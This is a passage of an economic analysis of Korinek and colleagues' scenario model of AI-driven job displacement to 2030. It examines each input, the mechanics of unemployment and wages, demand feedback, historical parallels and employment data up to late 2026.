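Economists disagree about that elasticity, and Korinek and colleagues cite estimates from below one to above one. The choice hardly affects the number of jobs in the extreme scenario, where cognitive employment falls by 22 to 24 percent at any value between 0 and 1. It has more effect on how income is divided between workers and owners of capital.

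To see which of the five inputs produce the large number, one can keep four of them at their extreme values and set the fifth to its modest value:

| Input changed | New value | Fall in cognitive employment |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 23% |
| Gain per instance | 0.30 instead of 0.80 | 23% |
| Automated share | 0.50 instead of 0.90 | 15% |
| New-task ratio | 0.50 instead of 0 | 10% |
| Share of tasks affected | 0.20 instead of 0.50 | 8% |
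| Adoption | 0.20 instead of 0.60 | 6% |

The gain per task has almost no effect on job losses, because a worker loses a task to a machine whether the machine is slightly or vastly cheaper. The gain is central to economic growth, though, because productivity rises roughly in proportion to *m* × *d* × *a*. It is therefore consistent to expect large job losses and little growth, and evidence that AI makes workers much faster is a poor guide to how many of them an employer will need.

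The extreme result requires extreme values for all four of the other inputs. Changing any one of them to its modest value cuts the job loss by at least a third.

### How much of the work AI can do

The starting value of *m*, 0.14, comes from a measure called observed exposure, which Massenkoff and McCrory presented in a research note for Anthropic in March 2026. They started with the tasks that O*NET lists for about 800 occupations and with ratings that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, a team led by OpenAI researchers, published in 2023. A task scored 1 if a language model alone could make it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if the model needed additional software to do so, and 0 otherwise. Massenkoff and McCrory then counted a task with a score above 0 only if people used Claude for it often enough in their work. They gave full weight to automated use and half weight to assistance, and averaged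 the results, weighting each task by the time workers spend on it.

By this measure, Claude covers 75 percent of a computer programmer's work and 67 percent of a data entry clerk's. It covers none of the work of three in ten American workers, including cooks, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics. Korinek and colleagues put average coverage at 22 percent for cognitive occupations, 1 percent for other occupations and 14 percent overall. They call their estimate conservative because it gives AI assistance half weight, counts rarely seen tasks as zero and uses data from late 2025.

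Korinek and colleagues start from observed use, but they chose the 2030 values of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to span the range of what Eloundou and colleagues had rated as feasible, which is much more than people use AI for now. In computer and mathematical occupations, for example, Massenkoff and McCrory found that Claude covered 33 percent of the work, while the ratings implied 94 percent. Part of the extreme scenario's rise from 0.14 to 0.50, which is near the top of the feasible range, therefore comes from the switch in measure. Massenkoff and McCrory expect use to catch up with feasibility, which could justify the switch, but the scenarios disagree about how fast that will happen.

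Neither measure is very reliable. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, compared task shares from chat logs at Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft with their own national survey of workers. No two of the four sources correlated above 0.4. They traced much of the disagreement to the software that sorts conversations into tasks, which has the text but usually not the user's occupation. When a lawyer polishes a brief, the task is drafting a legal document, but the software may classify the conversation as editing. More than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations were classified as editing, although only 2.4 percent of workers are in occupations whose official task list includes it. Bick and colleagues conclude that occupational measures built from chat logs, including Massenkoff and McCrory's, are probably inaccurate. They do not say whether the true average is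 above or below 0.14.

The feasibility ratings have also aged. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research arm of the AI company Cohere, reviews how researchers have used them since 2023. It cites Yin and colleagues, who applied the original rating instructions with three newer models, ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. Average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 depending on which model did the rating. The models disagreed most about supervisors and about jobs that mix mental and physical work. An assumption that AI will affect half of all tasks cannot be much more precise than the ratings behind it.

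Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, used a more transparent method, in which a language model played a worker, broke each task into steps, and estimated how much time a chatbot would save on each step. They found that in 47 percent of occupations, AI could save at least a quarter of the time on at least half of the tasks. Older rating instructions, updated for current models, gave 69 percent. The step-by-step method gives a lower figure because it accounts for obstacles that a general rating misses. For example, a chatbot can add up a restaurant's waiting list but cannot call the customers without a link to the phone system.

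Their estimates apply to chatbots, and the ten models they tested all date from 2025 or earlier. AI agents have improved a great deal since then. One measure is the Remote Labor Index, a test in which AI agents attempt real freelance projects. A project counts as done only if the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When the index was introduced in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3 percent for the company's newest public model, about twice the next best in its table. That month METR, an organization that measures AI by the length of the tasks it can complete, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as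 between March 2024 and October 2025.

By this measure, AI has improved faster than the modest scenario implies, since that scenario has *m* rising only from 0.14 to 0.20 in three and a half years. An *m* of 0.50 by 2030 no longer looks far-fetched. But freelance projects are an unusually favorable case for AI, because they come with a written brief and the finished work is a file. Office employees also deal with live conversations, confidential records and systems that outsiders cannot access, and a high score on freelance work does not show that AI can handle those.

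The public's forecasts depend on how the question is asked. In August 2026 Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults about eight tasks, ranging from routine business emails to a Nobel-level discovery. The median respondent expected AI to do six of them as well as a skilled professional by 2030. In the model, that corresponds to an *m* of 0.44, close to the extreme scenario. But when employed respondents were asked what share of their own working hours AI could handle by then, the median answer in cognitive occupations was 27 percent. That would make *m* about 0.17, less than in the modest scenario. Respondents may underrate the threat to their own jobs, or they may know things about their work that the eight tasks don't capture.

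### How much of it employers use

Adoption starts at 0.10, which Korinek and colleagues derived from Census Bureau surveys. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18 percent of American firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. These firms employed 32 percent of workers, since large firms adopt AI more readily. Firms expected adoption to reach 22 percent within six months. Adoption was already 50 to 60 percent among very large companies in information, finance and professional services.

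Most of that use was narrow. Of the firms with AI, 57 percent used it in three or fewer functions, most often sales and marketing. Among firms whose workers used generative AI in their tasks, 65 percent reported three or fewer kinds of task, typically writing, analyzing documents and searching for information. Korinek and colleagues therefore reduced the survey figures to 0.10, reasoning that firms with AI apply it to few tasks and to only some instances of each. They were clearly right to lower the figures, but the size of the reduction is a judgment, because no survey measures what share of contract reviews, for example, involve AI.

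Headline adoption rates differ so much because they measure different things. In a Federal Reserve staff note described by TechInformed, about 18 percent of firms had adopted AI, about 41 percent of workers used generative AI for work, and 78 percent of the labor force worked at firms that had adopted it. All three figures are for around late 2025, and none of them measures *d*. A reader who uses 78 percent instead of 10 percent in the model will conclude that AI already does a tenth of all work in the country.

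Bick and colleagues come closest to measuring the model's inputs. In four survey waves between August 2025 and May 2026, each with about 5,000 adults, they asked workers which of the ten most important tasks in their occupation they did, and for which of those they regularly used generative AI. More than 20 percent of workers used it in four out of five occupations, but more than 70 percent did in only one in six. No individual task had a usage rate above 70 percent. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a short summary of the same research, adds that at least half of workers used AI for fewer than 3 percent of tasks.

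The extreme scenario requires far more than that. By the start of 2030, AI would have to do 60 percent of the task instances across four-fifths of cognitive work, and nine-tenths of those with no worker involved. Workers who regularly use AI for a task still do many instances without it, so survey rates overstate *d*. If firms kept adopting AI at the rate they expected in early 2026, four percentage points every six months, about half of them would use it for at least one function by early 2030. Raising *d* to 0.60 would require much faster adoption and much deeper use within each firm.

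AI adoption could grow quickly by 2030. Bick and colleagues found that people who use AI for one purpose tend to extend it to others. They interpret this to mean that workers have to learn to use AI only once, after which further uses take little effort. If they are right, workers will use AI more even if the technology doesn't improve. Agents that operate other software could also remove some of the obstacles that hold back chatbots. Korinek and colleagues point out that a pace of 0.60 is slower than the recent uptake of the leading language models, but also that earlier technologies spread much more slowly.

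The obstacles explain why AI is used for so much less work than it could do. Wan and colleagues found that Claude's users made little or no use of it for 79 percent of the tasks on which AI could save at least a quarter of the time. Apart from physical work and live interaction, they identified privacy rules and proprietary computer systems as the main obstacles to further savings. Bick and colleagues found that clerical and administrative workers also use AI less than the exposure ratings predict, and suggest that compliance rules, data privacy and modest technical skills may be responsible. Workers with more freedom to organize their own work use AI more than the ratings predict. Better models will not change a hospital's privacy rules, and a company that already has a capable model may take years to connect it to its records.

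Korinek and colleagues assume that *m* and *d* follow S-shaped curves, growing slowly at first and then faster until they near a ceiling. On that assumption, AI would handle about 1.9 percent of all task instances in mid-2027 in the modest scenario, 2.8 percent in the substantial one and 4.5 percent in the extreme one. In the extreme scenario, the share would triple within a year of the starting point.

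### Whether AI replaces the worker or helps

Korinek and colleagues base the automated share on Anthropic's classification of how people use Claude. About half of the conversations on its consumer site look like automation, meaning the user hands over a task and Claude carries it out. Among businesses that build Claude into their own software, the figure is about three-quarters. The modest scenario's 0.50 is therefore close to consumer use today, and the substantial scenario's 0.75 is close to business use. The extreme scenario's 0.90 is an assumption about a world where agents do most of the work.

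Automation has a narrower meaning in the model than in the usage data. In the model, an automated instance needs no worker. If someone asks Claude to write a report, reads it, corrects two paragraphs and sends it to a client, the conversation counts as delegation in the usage data, but a person has still done part of the job. Counting that conversation as full automation exaggerates how much labor it saves.

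Firms describe their own use of AI differently. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 66 percent of firms with AI used it only to augment workers' tasks, and that AI had led to job cuts in 2 percent of firms. These answers date from the winter of 2025–26, before the latest agents were released. The study also found that firms were more likely to report staff reductions if they had put AI into more functions and invested more in operating it. Individual workers' use of AI was not linked to staff reductions once the researchers accounted for the firm's wider use and investment. This pattern supports an automated share that rises as companies reorganize around AI, so the constant share of 0.90 in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario seems too high for 2026. This barely affects their results for 2030, because AI does so little of the work in 2026.

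### How much faster AI makes the work

Korinek and colleagues take their starting gains of 0.30 to 0.45 from field trials and from companies that lead in using AI. One source is a study of Anthropic's own staff, who are not typical office workers. The gains are net of the time people spend checking and correcting. They are only about a quarter of the 1.6 that Anthropic researchers had estimated from Claude conversations, which would mean work done five times as fast. The gain stays at 0.30 in the modest scenario and rises by 0.10 a year to 0.80 in the extreme one.

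So measurements give some support for the gain in 2026 but none for 2030. The public is just as divided. In the August survey, about 30 percent expected AI to save no time even on a task that suits it, while 49 percent expected it to cut the time by at least half. Since the gain barely affects the number of jobs lost, this disagreement matters much more for the forecast of a 32 percent larger economy than for the forecast of unemployment.

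### How many new tasks AI creates

The new-task ratio has the longest historical record of the five inputs, and the extreme scenario departs furthest from that record. Korinek and colleagues use estimates by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. The ratio was roughly 1 between 1947 and 1987, when new tasks for American workers appeared about as fast as machines took over old ones, and about one-half between 1987 and 2017.

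The modest scenario uses a ratio of 0.50 new tasks per automated task, the lower of the two historical values, and no scenario uses the higher one. In the extreme scenario, the ratio is zero and cognitive employment falls by 23 percent. With the other inputs unchanged, it would fall by 10 percent at the ratio of the past few decades, and by less than 1 percent if each automated task led to one new task. An economy-wide ratio of zero has no precedent in those seventy years.

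The ratio may be lower than in the past. The historical estimates cover periods of thirty and forty years, and new kinds of work may take longer to develop than the three and a half years between mid-2026 and 2030. The machines that took over old tasks in the twentieth century could not do the new ones, but AI might do both. Amodei argued this when he said that developers keep closing the gaps in which people find work. Still, people already do work that AI has created, such as checking its output and deciding what to delegate to it. A ratio of zero would mean that such work adds up to nothing by 2030, even though AI would supposedly be doing almost half of all cognitive work. A ratio below 0.50 seems plausible, but zero works better as a lower limit than as an expectation.

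Nobody has yet measured the ratio for AI. Lund and colleagues point out that exposure scores cannot help, because researchers calculate them from a fixed list of tasks, which leaves out tasks that do not exist yet. O*NET's quarterly updates have added and dropped tasks since 2023. These updates might eventually provide a measure, although they add new work only after it has become established.

### Whether exposed occupations shrink

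All five inputs assume that occupations in which AI can do more of the work will lose more jobs. Earlier exposure scores give little support for that. Massenkoff and McCrory cite a well-known attempt to identify jobs that companies could move abroad, which classed roughly a quarter of American jobs as vulnerable, but a decade later most of those jobs were still growing at a healthy rate. Their own measure, observed exposure, does slightly better. For every 10 additional points of exposure, the government's projection of an occupation's growth from 2024 to 2034 is 0.6 percentage points lower. They found no such relationship with the older feasibility ratings alone. Even the better result compares one projection with another, not with actual job growth.

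Lund and colleagues report a study by Frank and colleagues that tested exposure scores against unemployment risk. The scores were only weakly related to one another, and some pointed in opposite directions. No single score predicted unemployment risk well, but a combination of five explained about 30 percent of the differences in risk between occupations. Lund and colleagues also review a study by Dominski and Lee, who linked higher exposure to lower employment and shorter hours, using scores that they updated as AI improved. In another study in the review, Klein Teeselink and Carey found that automation led to job losses and stagnant pay only where it reduced the expertise a job requires.

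These findings suggest that exposure identifies which jobs AI may affect, but that the effect on workers depends on which tasks AI takes over and which remain. A bookkeeper may become more valuable if AI takes over routine entries and leaves the difficult judgments, but becomes easier to replace if AI takes over those judgments. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model omits this distinction, since all cognitive workers in it are identical.

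Some economists who read an early draft also questioned whether occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all, which Anthropic lists among the open criticisms. The model cannot be used to test this, because its assumptions rule out growth in cognitive employment. As long as each automated task creates no more than one new task, and customers spend less than the full saving from lower prices on buying more, AI always reduces the number of cognitive workers the economy needs. Even in the modest scenario, cognitive employment would grow only if the elasticity between tasks were above about 2.3 instead of 0.5. Huang's reply to Amodei depends on a condition of that kind, which may hold for software and fail for tax returns, but the model puts both in the same group.

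## How displacement turns into unemployment, lower wages or new jobs

In the extreme scenario, AI cuts the number of cognitive workers the economy needs by 23 percent by 2030. If the people affected could move at once into construction, care work or cooking, unemployment would stay at its normal 3.8 percent. Korinek and colleagues get 11.9 percent because, in their model, pay in cognitive occupations falls too slowly to keep everyone employed there, and people who lose those jobs have trouble getting hired elsewhere.

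### A displaced office worker's month

Suppose a claims analyst works for an insurance company in late 2029. Employers could keep every analyst if pay fell far enough, but in the model pay falls only halfway to that level in a year, or about 6 percent of the way in a month.

At the resulting pay, employers want fewer office workers than they have. By the end of 2029 the number they want is falling by roughly 1.5 percent a month, so a company with 1,000 office staff needs about 15 fewer each month. About six in every 1,000 cognitive workers normally quit each month, but in these conditions only about three do because other jobs are scarce. The company leaves those three positions empty and lays off twelve people, including the analyst.

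She looks for another office job and finds nothing, because cognitive employers advertise no openings in months when they are laying people off. Employers in the other occupations do advertise, to replace people who leave and to fill half of their remaining shortage each month. But her search there counts for only 4 percent as much as that of someone who already works in the field. Even an ideally placed applicant has at most a 76 percent chance of being hired in a month, so hers is at most 0.04 × 76, or 3 percent. In normal times, her monthly chance would be about 21 percent.

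If people in her position have a 3 percent chance of finding a job each month, about 70 percent are still unemployed after a year, and nearly half after two. The extreme scenario cuts her chance of finding a job by six-sevenths, compared with about half in the 2008 financial crisis.

The result therefore depends heavily on the penalty for searching outside one's old occupation, and the extreme value used for it is an assumption. Korinek and colleagues estimate the penalty at 0.17 in normal times, where 1 would mean no disadvantage. Between 2010 and 2019, 19 percent of unemployed cognitive workers who found a job took one outside cognitive occupations, and 11 percent of those from other occupations moved the opposite way. Multiplying the odds of the two moves (19 to 81 and 11 to 89) and taking the square root gives 0.17. This method cancels out differences in how readily the two groups of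 employers hire.

The substantial scenario uses a penalty of 0.08 and the extreme one 0.04. Korinek and colleagues give two reasons for setting the penalty below its historical value. Managers and professionals cross over 10 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for sales and office staff, and a penalty fitted only to managers and professionals would be about 0.09. Crossing is also presumably harder when millions of people attempt it at once. The data give some support to 0.08, but 0.04 is a guess about how much harder it would be. In Korinek and colleagues' August survey, the median adult expected a displaced worker to need about eight months to find a job in a new occupation, which corresponds to a penalty of about 0.06.

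The model's guess at the penalty for switching occupations may be too high. Few managers become electricians today, partly because they can usually find another management job. In the extreme scenario they can't, and pay in the other occupations is 34 percent higher than it would be without AI, while cognitive pay is 11.5 percent lower. Many people would surely try harder to switch, but the model keeps the penalty the same however large the pay gap becomes.

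### Where people are in 2030

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search penalty (1 = no disadvantage) | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Cognitive pay against the no-AI path | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in other occupations against the no-AI path | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

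In today's labor force, the extreme scenario eliminates about 22 million cognitive jobs. Unemployment rises by 13.8 million, so other occupations add only about 8 million jobs, or 37 percent of the number lost. Some of those jobs go to people who already belonged to these occupations, whose unemployment rate falls from 5.4 percent to under 4 percent because employers are competing for staff. The share of displaced cognitive workers who find other work is therefore closer to a third. NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* likewise reports that nearly 14 percent of workers lose their jobs in this scenario and that less than half of them find new ones. In the substantial scenario, about two-thirds of the lost jobs reappear in other occupations.

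Job losses on the scale of the extreme scenario cannot by themselves produce 20 percent unemployment. Even if no displaced worker found another job, the unemployment rate would be about 16.7 percent, which is the normal 3.8 percent plus job losses equal to 12.9 percent of the labor force.

### How much depends on wages

Korinek and colleagues reran the extreme scenario with cognitive pay adjusting at different speeds.

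| Time for pay to close half the gap | Cognitive pay against the no-AI path | Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | Unemployment, cognitive workers | Unemployment, all workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fully flexible) | −42.2% | −1.3% | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 1 year (the scenario as published) | −11.5% | −21.5% | 17.9% | 11.9% |
| 2.4 years | −2.9% | −25.9% | 21.7% | 13.9% |
| 7 years | +2.8% | −28.5% | 24.0% | 15.2% |

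AI does the same work in all four rows. If pay is fully flexible, almost everyone keeps an office job but earns 42 percent less than they would have without AI, and unemployment is below normal. If pay hardly moves, the people who keep their jobs lose no pay, but more than a quarter of the jobs disappear. An unemployment forecast therefore depends on what it assumes about wages.

The highest overall unemployment rate in any of the paper's tables is 15.2 percent. The model would reach 20 percent only with both the slowest wage adjustment and almost no re-employment, which together would give about 21 percent.

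The evidence on wage rigidity is mixed. Employers reset the base pay of existing staff about once a year and rarely cut it, which by itself would suggest the seven-year row. The pay of new hires, however, moves almost in step with productivity. Korinek and colleagues use one year in every scenario because the shock would be large, visible and permanent, and because pay cuts became common in 2009 and 2020. Layoffs depend mostly on what existing staff cost, so the evidence on their pay seems more relevant, and it favors 14 or 15 percent over 12. But the published scenario doesn't require dramatic cuts, because cognitive pay in 2030 is only slightly lower than in 2026 after inflation. If prices rose by 2 percent a year, employers could lower real pay by about 7 percent just by freezing salaries for three and a half years.

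The supply of capital, meaning how quickly the economy can add computers and other equipment, affects wages more than jobs. It does not enter the formula for how many cognitive workers the economy needs, but if capital is scarce, its owners collect more of the gains. The average wage in the extreme scenario is then 9.2 percent below its no-AI path instead of 9.7 percent above. Korinek and colleagues also describe a less dramatic case that may be worse for workers. In that case, capital is scarce and AI spreads as in the substantial scenario, but AI replaces workers as thoroughly as in the extreme one and creates no new tasks for them. GDP is only 7.2 percent higher, and workers' total income falls by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of GDP.

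Economists disagree about whether pay outside offices would rise at all. In Chicago Booth's *Are We Facing an AI Nightmare?*, Raghuram Rajan describes unemployed office workers lining up for jobs as gardeners, waiters and shop assistants and pushing down pay in those jobs. In the extreme scenario, gardeners and waiters earn a third more than they would without AI, though shop assistants count as cognitive workers. Part of the difference comes from the search penalty, which protects the people already in those jobs by keeping most newcomers out. The rest comes from demand. Korinek and colleagues assume that an economy producing 32 percent more will need many more builders and nurses' aides, whereas in Rajan's bleak case a few AI companies keep most of the gains. He considers that case less likely than one in which competition makes AI cheap.

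### What the model leaves out

Anthropic says its model does not cover highly capable robots, and Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely for that reason. Robots would raise unemployment, because people who leave office jobs are expected to find work in kitchens, warehouses and building sites. The effect by 2030 depends on how fast robots spread. In the extreme scenario, non-office occupations employ about 41 percent of the labor force. If robots took over one in twenty of those jobs and nobody who lost one found another, unemployment would be about 2 percentage points higher.

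Holding the labor force fixed makes the projected official unemployment rate too high, because in reality many displaced workers would stop looking for work and no longer be counted as unemployed. The treatment of young people probably makes the rate too low. The projection divides new entrants between employment and unemployment in the same proportions as everyone else, so a graduate in 2029 is as likely to have an office job as someone who has worked for years. If employers protect existing staff and stop recruiting, graduates will do much worse than that.

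Government action could raise or lower unemployment. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told NPR that growth on the scale of the extreme scenario would give governments options that are "unimaginable today" and that they "should get ready to spend." Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP, roughly the combined cost of Social Security and Medicare, would restore cognitive workers' income to its no-AI level. Such spending would support sales and therefore jobs. But Rajan warns that generous unemployment benefits also raise the pay employers must offer to draw people back to work, which reduces hiring. He also asks how anyone would tell a worker displaced by technology from one laid off for incompetence or because business was bad.

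### Whether lost spending could feed on itself

The most important omission is consumer demand. Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* that the model calculates GDP from what the economy can produce, without considering whether anyone can afford to buy it.

The best-known account of what could go wrong is Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), a fictional memo dated June 2028, when US unemployment has reached 10.2 percent and the stock market has fallen by 38 percent. Citrini calls it a scenario, not a prediction. In the memo, companies lay off office workers and spend part of the savings on AI. The people laid off buy less, so companies that sell to consumers lose revenue, cut more staff and buy more AI. An ordinary recession eventually corrects its own cause. For example, builders who have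 built too much stop building, and lower interest rates then revive construction. In the memo's recession, AI keeps getting better and cheaper while the economy shrinks, so nothing stops the cycle. People who find new work earn too little to restore the lost spending, such as a product manager who earned $180,000 and now earns $45,000 driving for Uber.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows why companies might keep replacing workers with AI even if they could all foresee that layoffs would reduce their sales. Suppose a worker costs $100 and AI can do the same work for $30, so replacing the worker saves $70. The worker recovers 30 percent of the lost income through a new job or benefits, and normally spends half of any income on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. If the industry consists of 20 equal companies, the one that replaced the worker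 bears only $1.75 of that loss and the other 19 bear the rest. Each company therefore largely ignores the lost sales when deciding how much to automate. With these values and many competitors, the industry automates twice as much as would be best for the companies' combined profits.

The argument explains why companies might automate too much, but it doesn't show that the economy would collapse. In the basic version, owners spend none of the savings on the industry's products. If they spent half, the $35 would come back and the problem would disappear. The problem also shrinks as displaced workers find jobs at similar pay. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say they have identified a vulnerability, not a crisis already under way.

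In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas calculates how weak demand could make the economy collapse. In his example, workers spend 90 cents of each additional dollar they receive and owners of capital spend 20 cents. If workers' share of national income falls from 60 to 5 percent while prices fall by 30 percent, consumers buy so much less that output drops by 48 percent, although the economy could produce more than ever. Imas doubts this will happen because people keep finding new things to want, savings usually finance investment, governments would probably act before the economy shrank, and a labor share of 5 percent is far below anything expected soon. But he thinks weak demand could hold growth down.

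His simplest version leaves out investment, and this omission strongly affects the result. With the same spending habits and the extreme scenario's labor share of 45 percent, output would still fall by about 17 percent. The effect on output therefore depends on what the owners of capital do with the money they don't spend.

Citadel Securities (2026), a trading firm, replied within days to the memo, which had captured Wall Street's attention that week (Fortune, 2026). The firm mainly argues that national accounts have to balance. If output rises, then consumption, investment, government spending or net exports must rise too, so output cannot boom while demand collapses. This is correct, and it answers the memo's claim that production could keep growing without the income reaching anyone who spends it. A slump is still possible, because companies that can't sell their products will make fewer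 of them, and the accounts then balance at a lower level. Citadel Securities also argues that wide automation would drive up the price of computing until people were cheaper for some tasks. This would slow both the layoffs and the loss of spending.

In the extreme scenario, workers' total income in 2030 is 0.5 percent higher than it would have been without AI, because gains in other occupations offset the losses of cognitive workers. The scenario therefore does not include the fall in wages that the memo describes. But output is 32 percent higher, and nearly all the additional income goes to owners of capital, so they would have to spend or invest most of it for the goods to be sold.

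The scenario implies enormous investment. The capital stock in 2030 is 56 percent above its no-AI path. Since the stock is normally worth 3.5 years of GDP, the additional capital is worth nearly two years of GDP, built in about three and a half years. Citadel Securities put AI investment in early 2026 at 2 percent of GDP a year. An investment boom as large as the scenario requires would easily replace the missing consumer spending, but it is hard to believe. Without it, the economy would produce much less than in the scenario, and companies would have less equipment to replace people with.

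Weak demand is still the most plausible way to get from 12 to 20 percent unemployment. In past American recessions, unemployment has risen by about half a point for each percent by which output fell short of capacity. At that rate, the additional 8 points would require a shortfall of about 16 percent, more than twice that of 2009. Even then, output would be about 11 percent higher than without AI, so unemployment could reach 20 percent without the economy shrinking. But anyone who forecasts this has to explain why investment, public spending and lower prices wouldn't close more of the gap.

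### What happened to displaced workers before

The model is too optimistic about people who change occupation. All workers in a group earn the same wage, and newcomers receive it immediately. Because the two groups start with equal pay, in the extreme scenario a claims analyst who becomes an electrician gets a raise. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that displaced workers have lost 10 to 20 percent of their pay when they found new jobs, with the losses concentrated among those who changed occupation.

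Some groups have lost more. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993) followed long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who lost jobs at struggling companies in the 1980s, and found that even years later they earned about 25 percent less than they would have otherwise. Davis and von Wachter (2011) found that men who lost jobs in mass layoffs eventually lost earnings worth 1.4 years of their old pay if national unemployment was below 6 percent at the time, and 2.8 years' worth if it was above 8 percent. In the extreme scenario, millions of people would lose their jobs while unemployment was that high.

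The model's re-employment rate is pessimistic, but a rate close to it has been recorded. The Bureau of Labor Statistics regularly surveys people who lost a job they had held for at least three years. In January 2010, after the financial crisis, about half of those displaced in the previous three years were working again, compared with about two-thirds in January 2024. The rate in the extreme scenario is lower than both, at one-third. Timing explains some of the difference, because job losses in the scenario accelerate up to 2030 and many of the people counted as unemployed have only just started looking for work.

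Competition from Chinese imports is a closer parallel because it permanently reduced demand for one kind of work. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013) compared American regions with more and less exposure to those imports between 1990 and 2007, and attributed about a quarter of the decline in manufacturing employment to the imports. In the more exposed regions, wages fell and jobs outside manufacturing did not make up for the losses. More of the people affected left the labor force than became unemployed, an adjustment the Anthropic model rules out. If office workers responded in the same way, the official unemployment rate would considerably understate the damage. Korinek and colleagues cite the episode as a case where the country as a whole gained from trade but most people who lost their jobs received no compensation.

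The comparison has limits. Chinese imports eliminated roughly 2 million American jobs over a decade, while the extreme scenario eliminates 22 million in less than four years. Factory closures were also concentrated in particular towns, where shops and services declined as a result. Office jobs are spread more widely, so a displaced analyst is more likely to live near employers who are hiring, though they may not consider her.

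Retraining could improve her chances, but its record is mixed. In a later study, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan found that a year of community college raised displaced workers' long-term earnings by about 9 percent for men and 13 percent for women, which would recover only part of a 25 percent loss. A large federal experiment in the 2010s found that access to government-funded training did not raise earnings within two and a half years. Programs that prepare people for specific jobs in industries with shortages have done better, raising earnings by more than 10 percent in several randomized trials. But those programs screened their applicants and trained at most a few thousand people at a time, while almost 14 million more people would be unemployed in the extreme scenario.

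## What employment data show up to late 2026

The US unemployment rate was 4.0 percent in November 2026, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 6.9 million unemployed people, 0.9 million fewer than the year before. Mass displacement of office workers would have pushed both numbers up. Studies of the period since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 broadly agree that no large, general loss of jobs has occurred. Employment of young people in occupations exposed to AI has clearly fallen behind, but economists disagree about whether AI is the reason.

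### The national figures

Unemployment fell because the labor force shrank, not because more people had jobs. Rainey reports that the labor force shrank by 1 million over the year. The number of unemployed people fell by 0.9 million, so the number with jobs must have been almost unchanged. The share of all adults who have a job is a better guide in these conditions because it does not depend on who is looking for one. It was 59.3 percent in November and has changed little since January. The net loss of 13.8 million jobs in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario would lower it by about 5 percentage points.

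Researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, tracked the share of workers in each occupation. If AI were eliminating whole kinds of jobs, this mix would change faster than usual. They calculated what percentage of workers would have to switch occupations to restore the mix of November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, and compared it with similar changes after personal computers and the internet arrived. Writing for Brookings about the first 33 months after the release, they describe a broadly stable labor market. The mix was changing slightly faster than in the early internet years, but the acceleration had begun before ChatGPT.

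This method would miss some kinds of harm to workers. For example, if software companies stopped hiring 23-year-olds and kept everyone else, the share of programmers in the workforce would fall only slowly at first. The 33-month period also ended in August 2025, before companies had today's AI agents.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence of harm comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ more than 26 million Americans. Its main sample consists of firms that appear in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. The study divides occupations into fifths by exposure to AI and tracks employment in each fifth by age.

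Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two fifths of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. About half of that shortfall is an actual decline, and the other half is growth that the exposed jobs missed. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Total employment at the firms in the data rose by about 6 percent, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth.

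Many articles still quote a 13 percent shortfall from the first version of the paper, which used data to July 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated it with a regression that controlled for shocks affecting whole firms. Their current, simpler comparison would have given 15 percent at the time, so the gap has widened by 4 points in eleven months, not 6.

Three details of the pattern fit AI as the cause:

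- Employers mostly reduced hiring of young people and did not increase dismissals.
- The declines are in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks. Where people use it mainly as a help, employment is flat or rising.
- Young people lost ground in occupations that depend on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, which AI handles well. Experienced workers gained in occupations that depend on practice.

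Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the patterns they found. The gap shrinks when they compare occupations with similar levels of education, and some of the differences between exposed and other jobs predate ChatGPT. Their sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), their summary of the paper, attributes the difference from the surveys mainly to education, health care and public administration.

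Other data also show young people struggling to enter exposed occupations, although the size of the effect varies. In their March 2026 note for Anthropic, Massenkoff and McCrory used the government's household survey to count how many people aged 22 to 25 started a new job each month. About 2 percent a month started one in occupations where they found no use of Claude, and that share held steady. Entry into the most exposed occupations began to fall behind in 2024. Averaged over the period since ChatGPT's release, entry into those occupations was 14 percent lower than in 2022, a result that is only just statistically significant. They found no such drop among people over 25.

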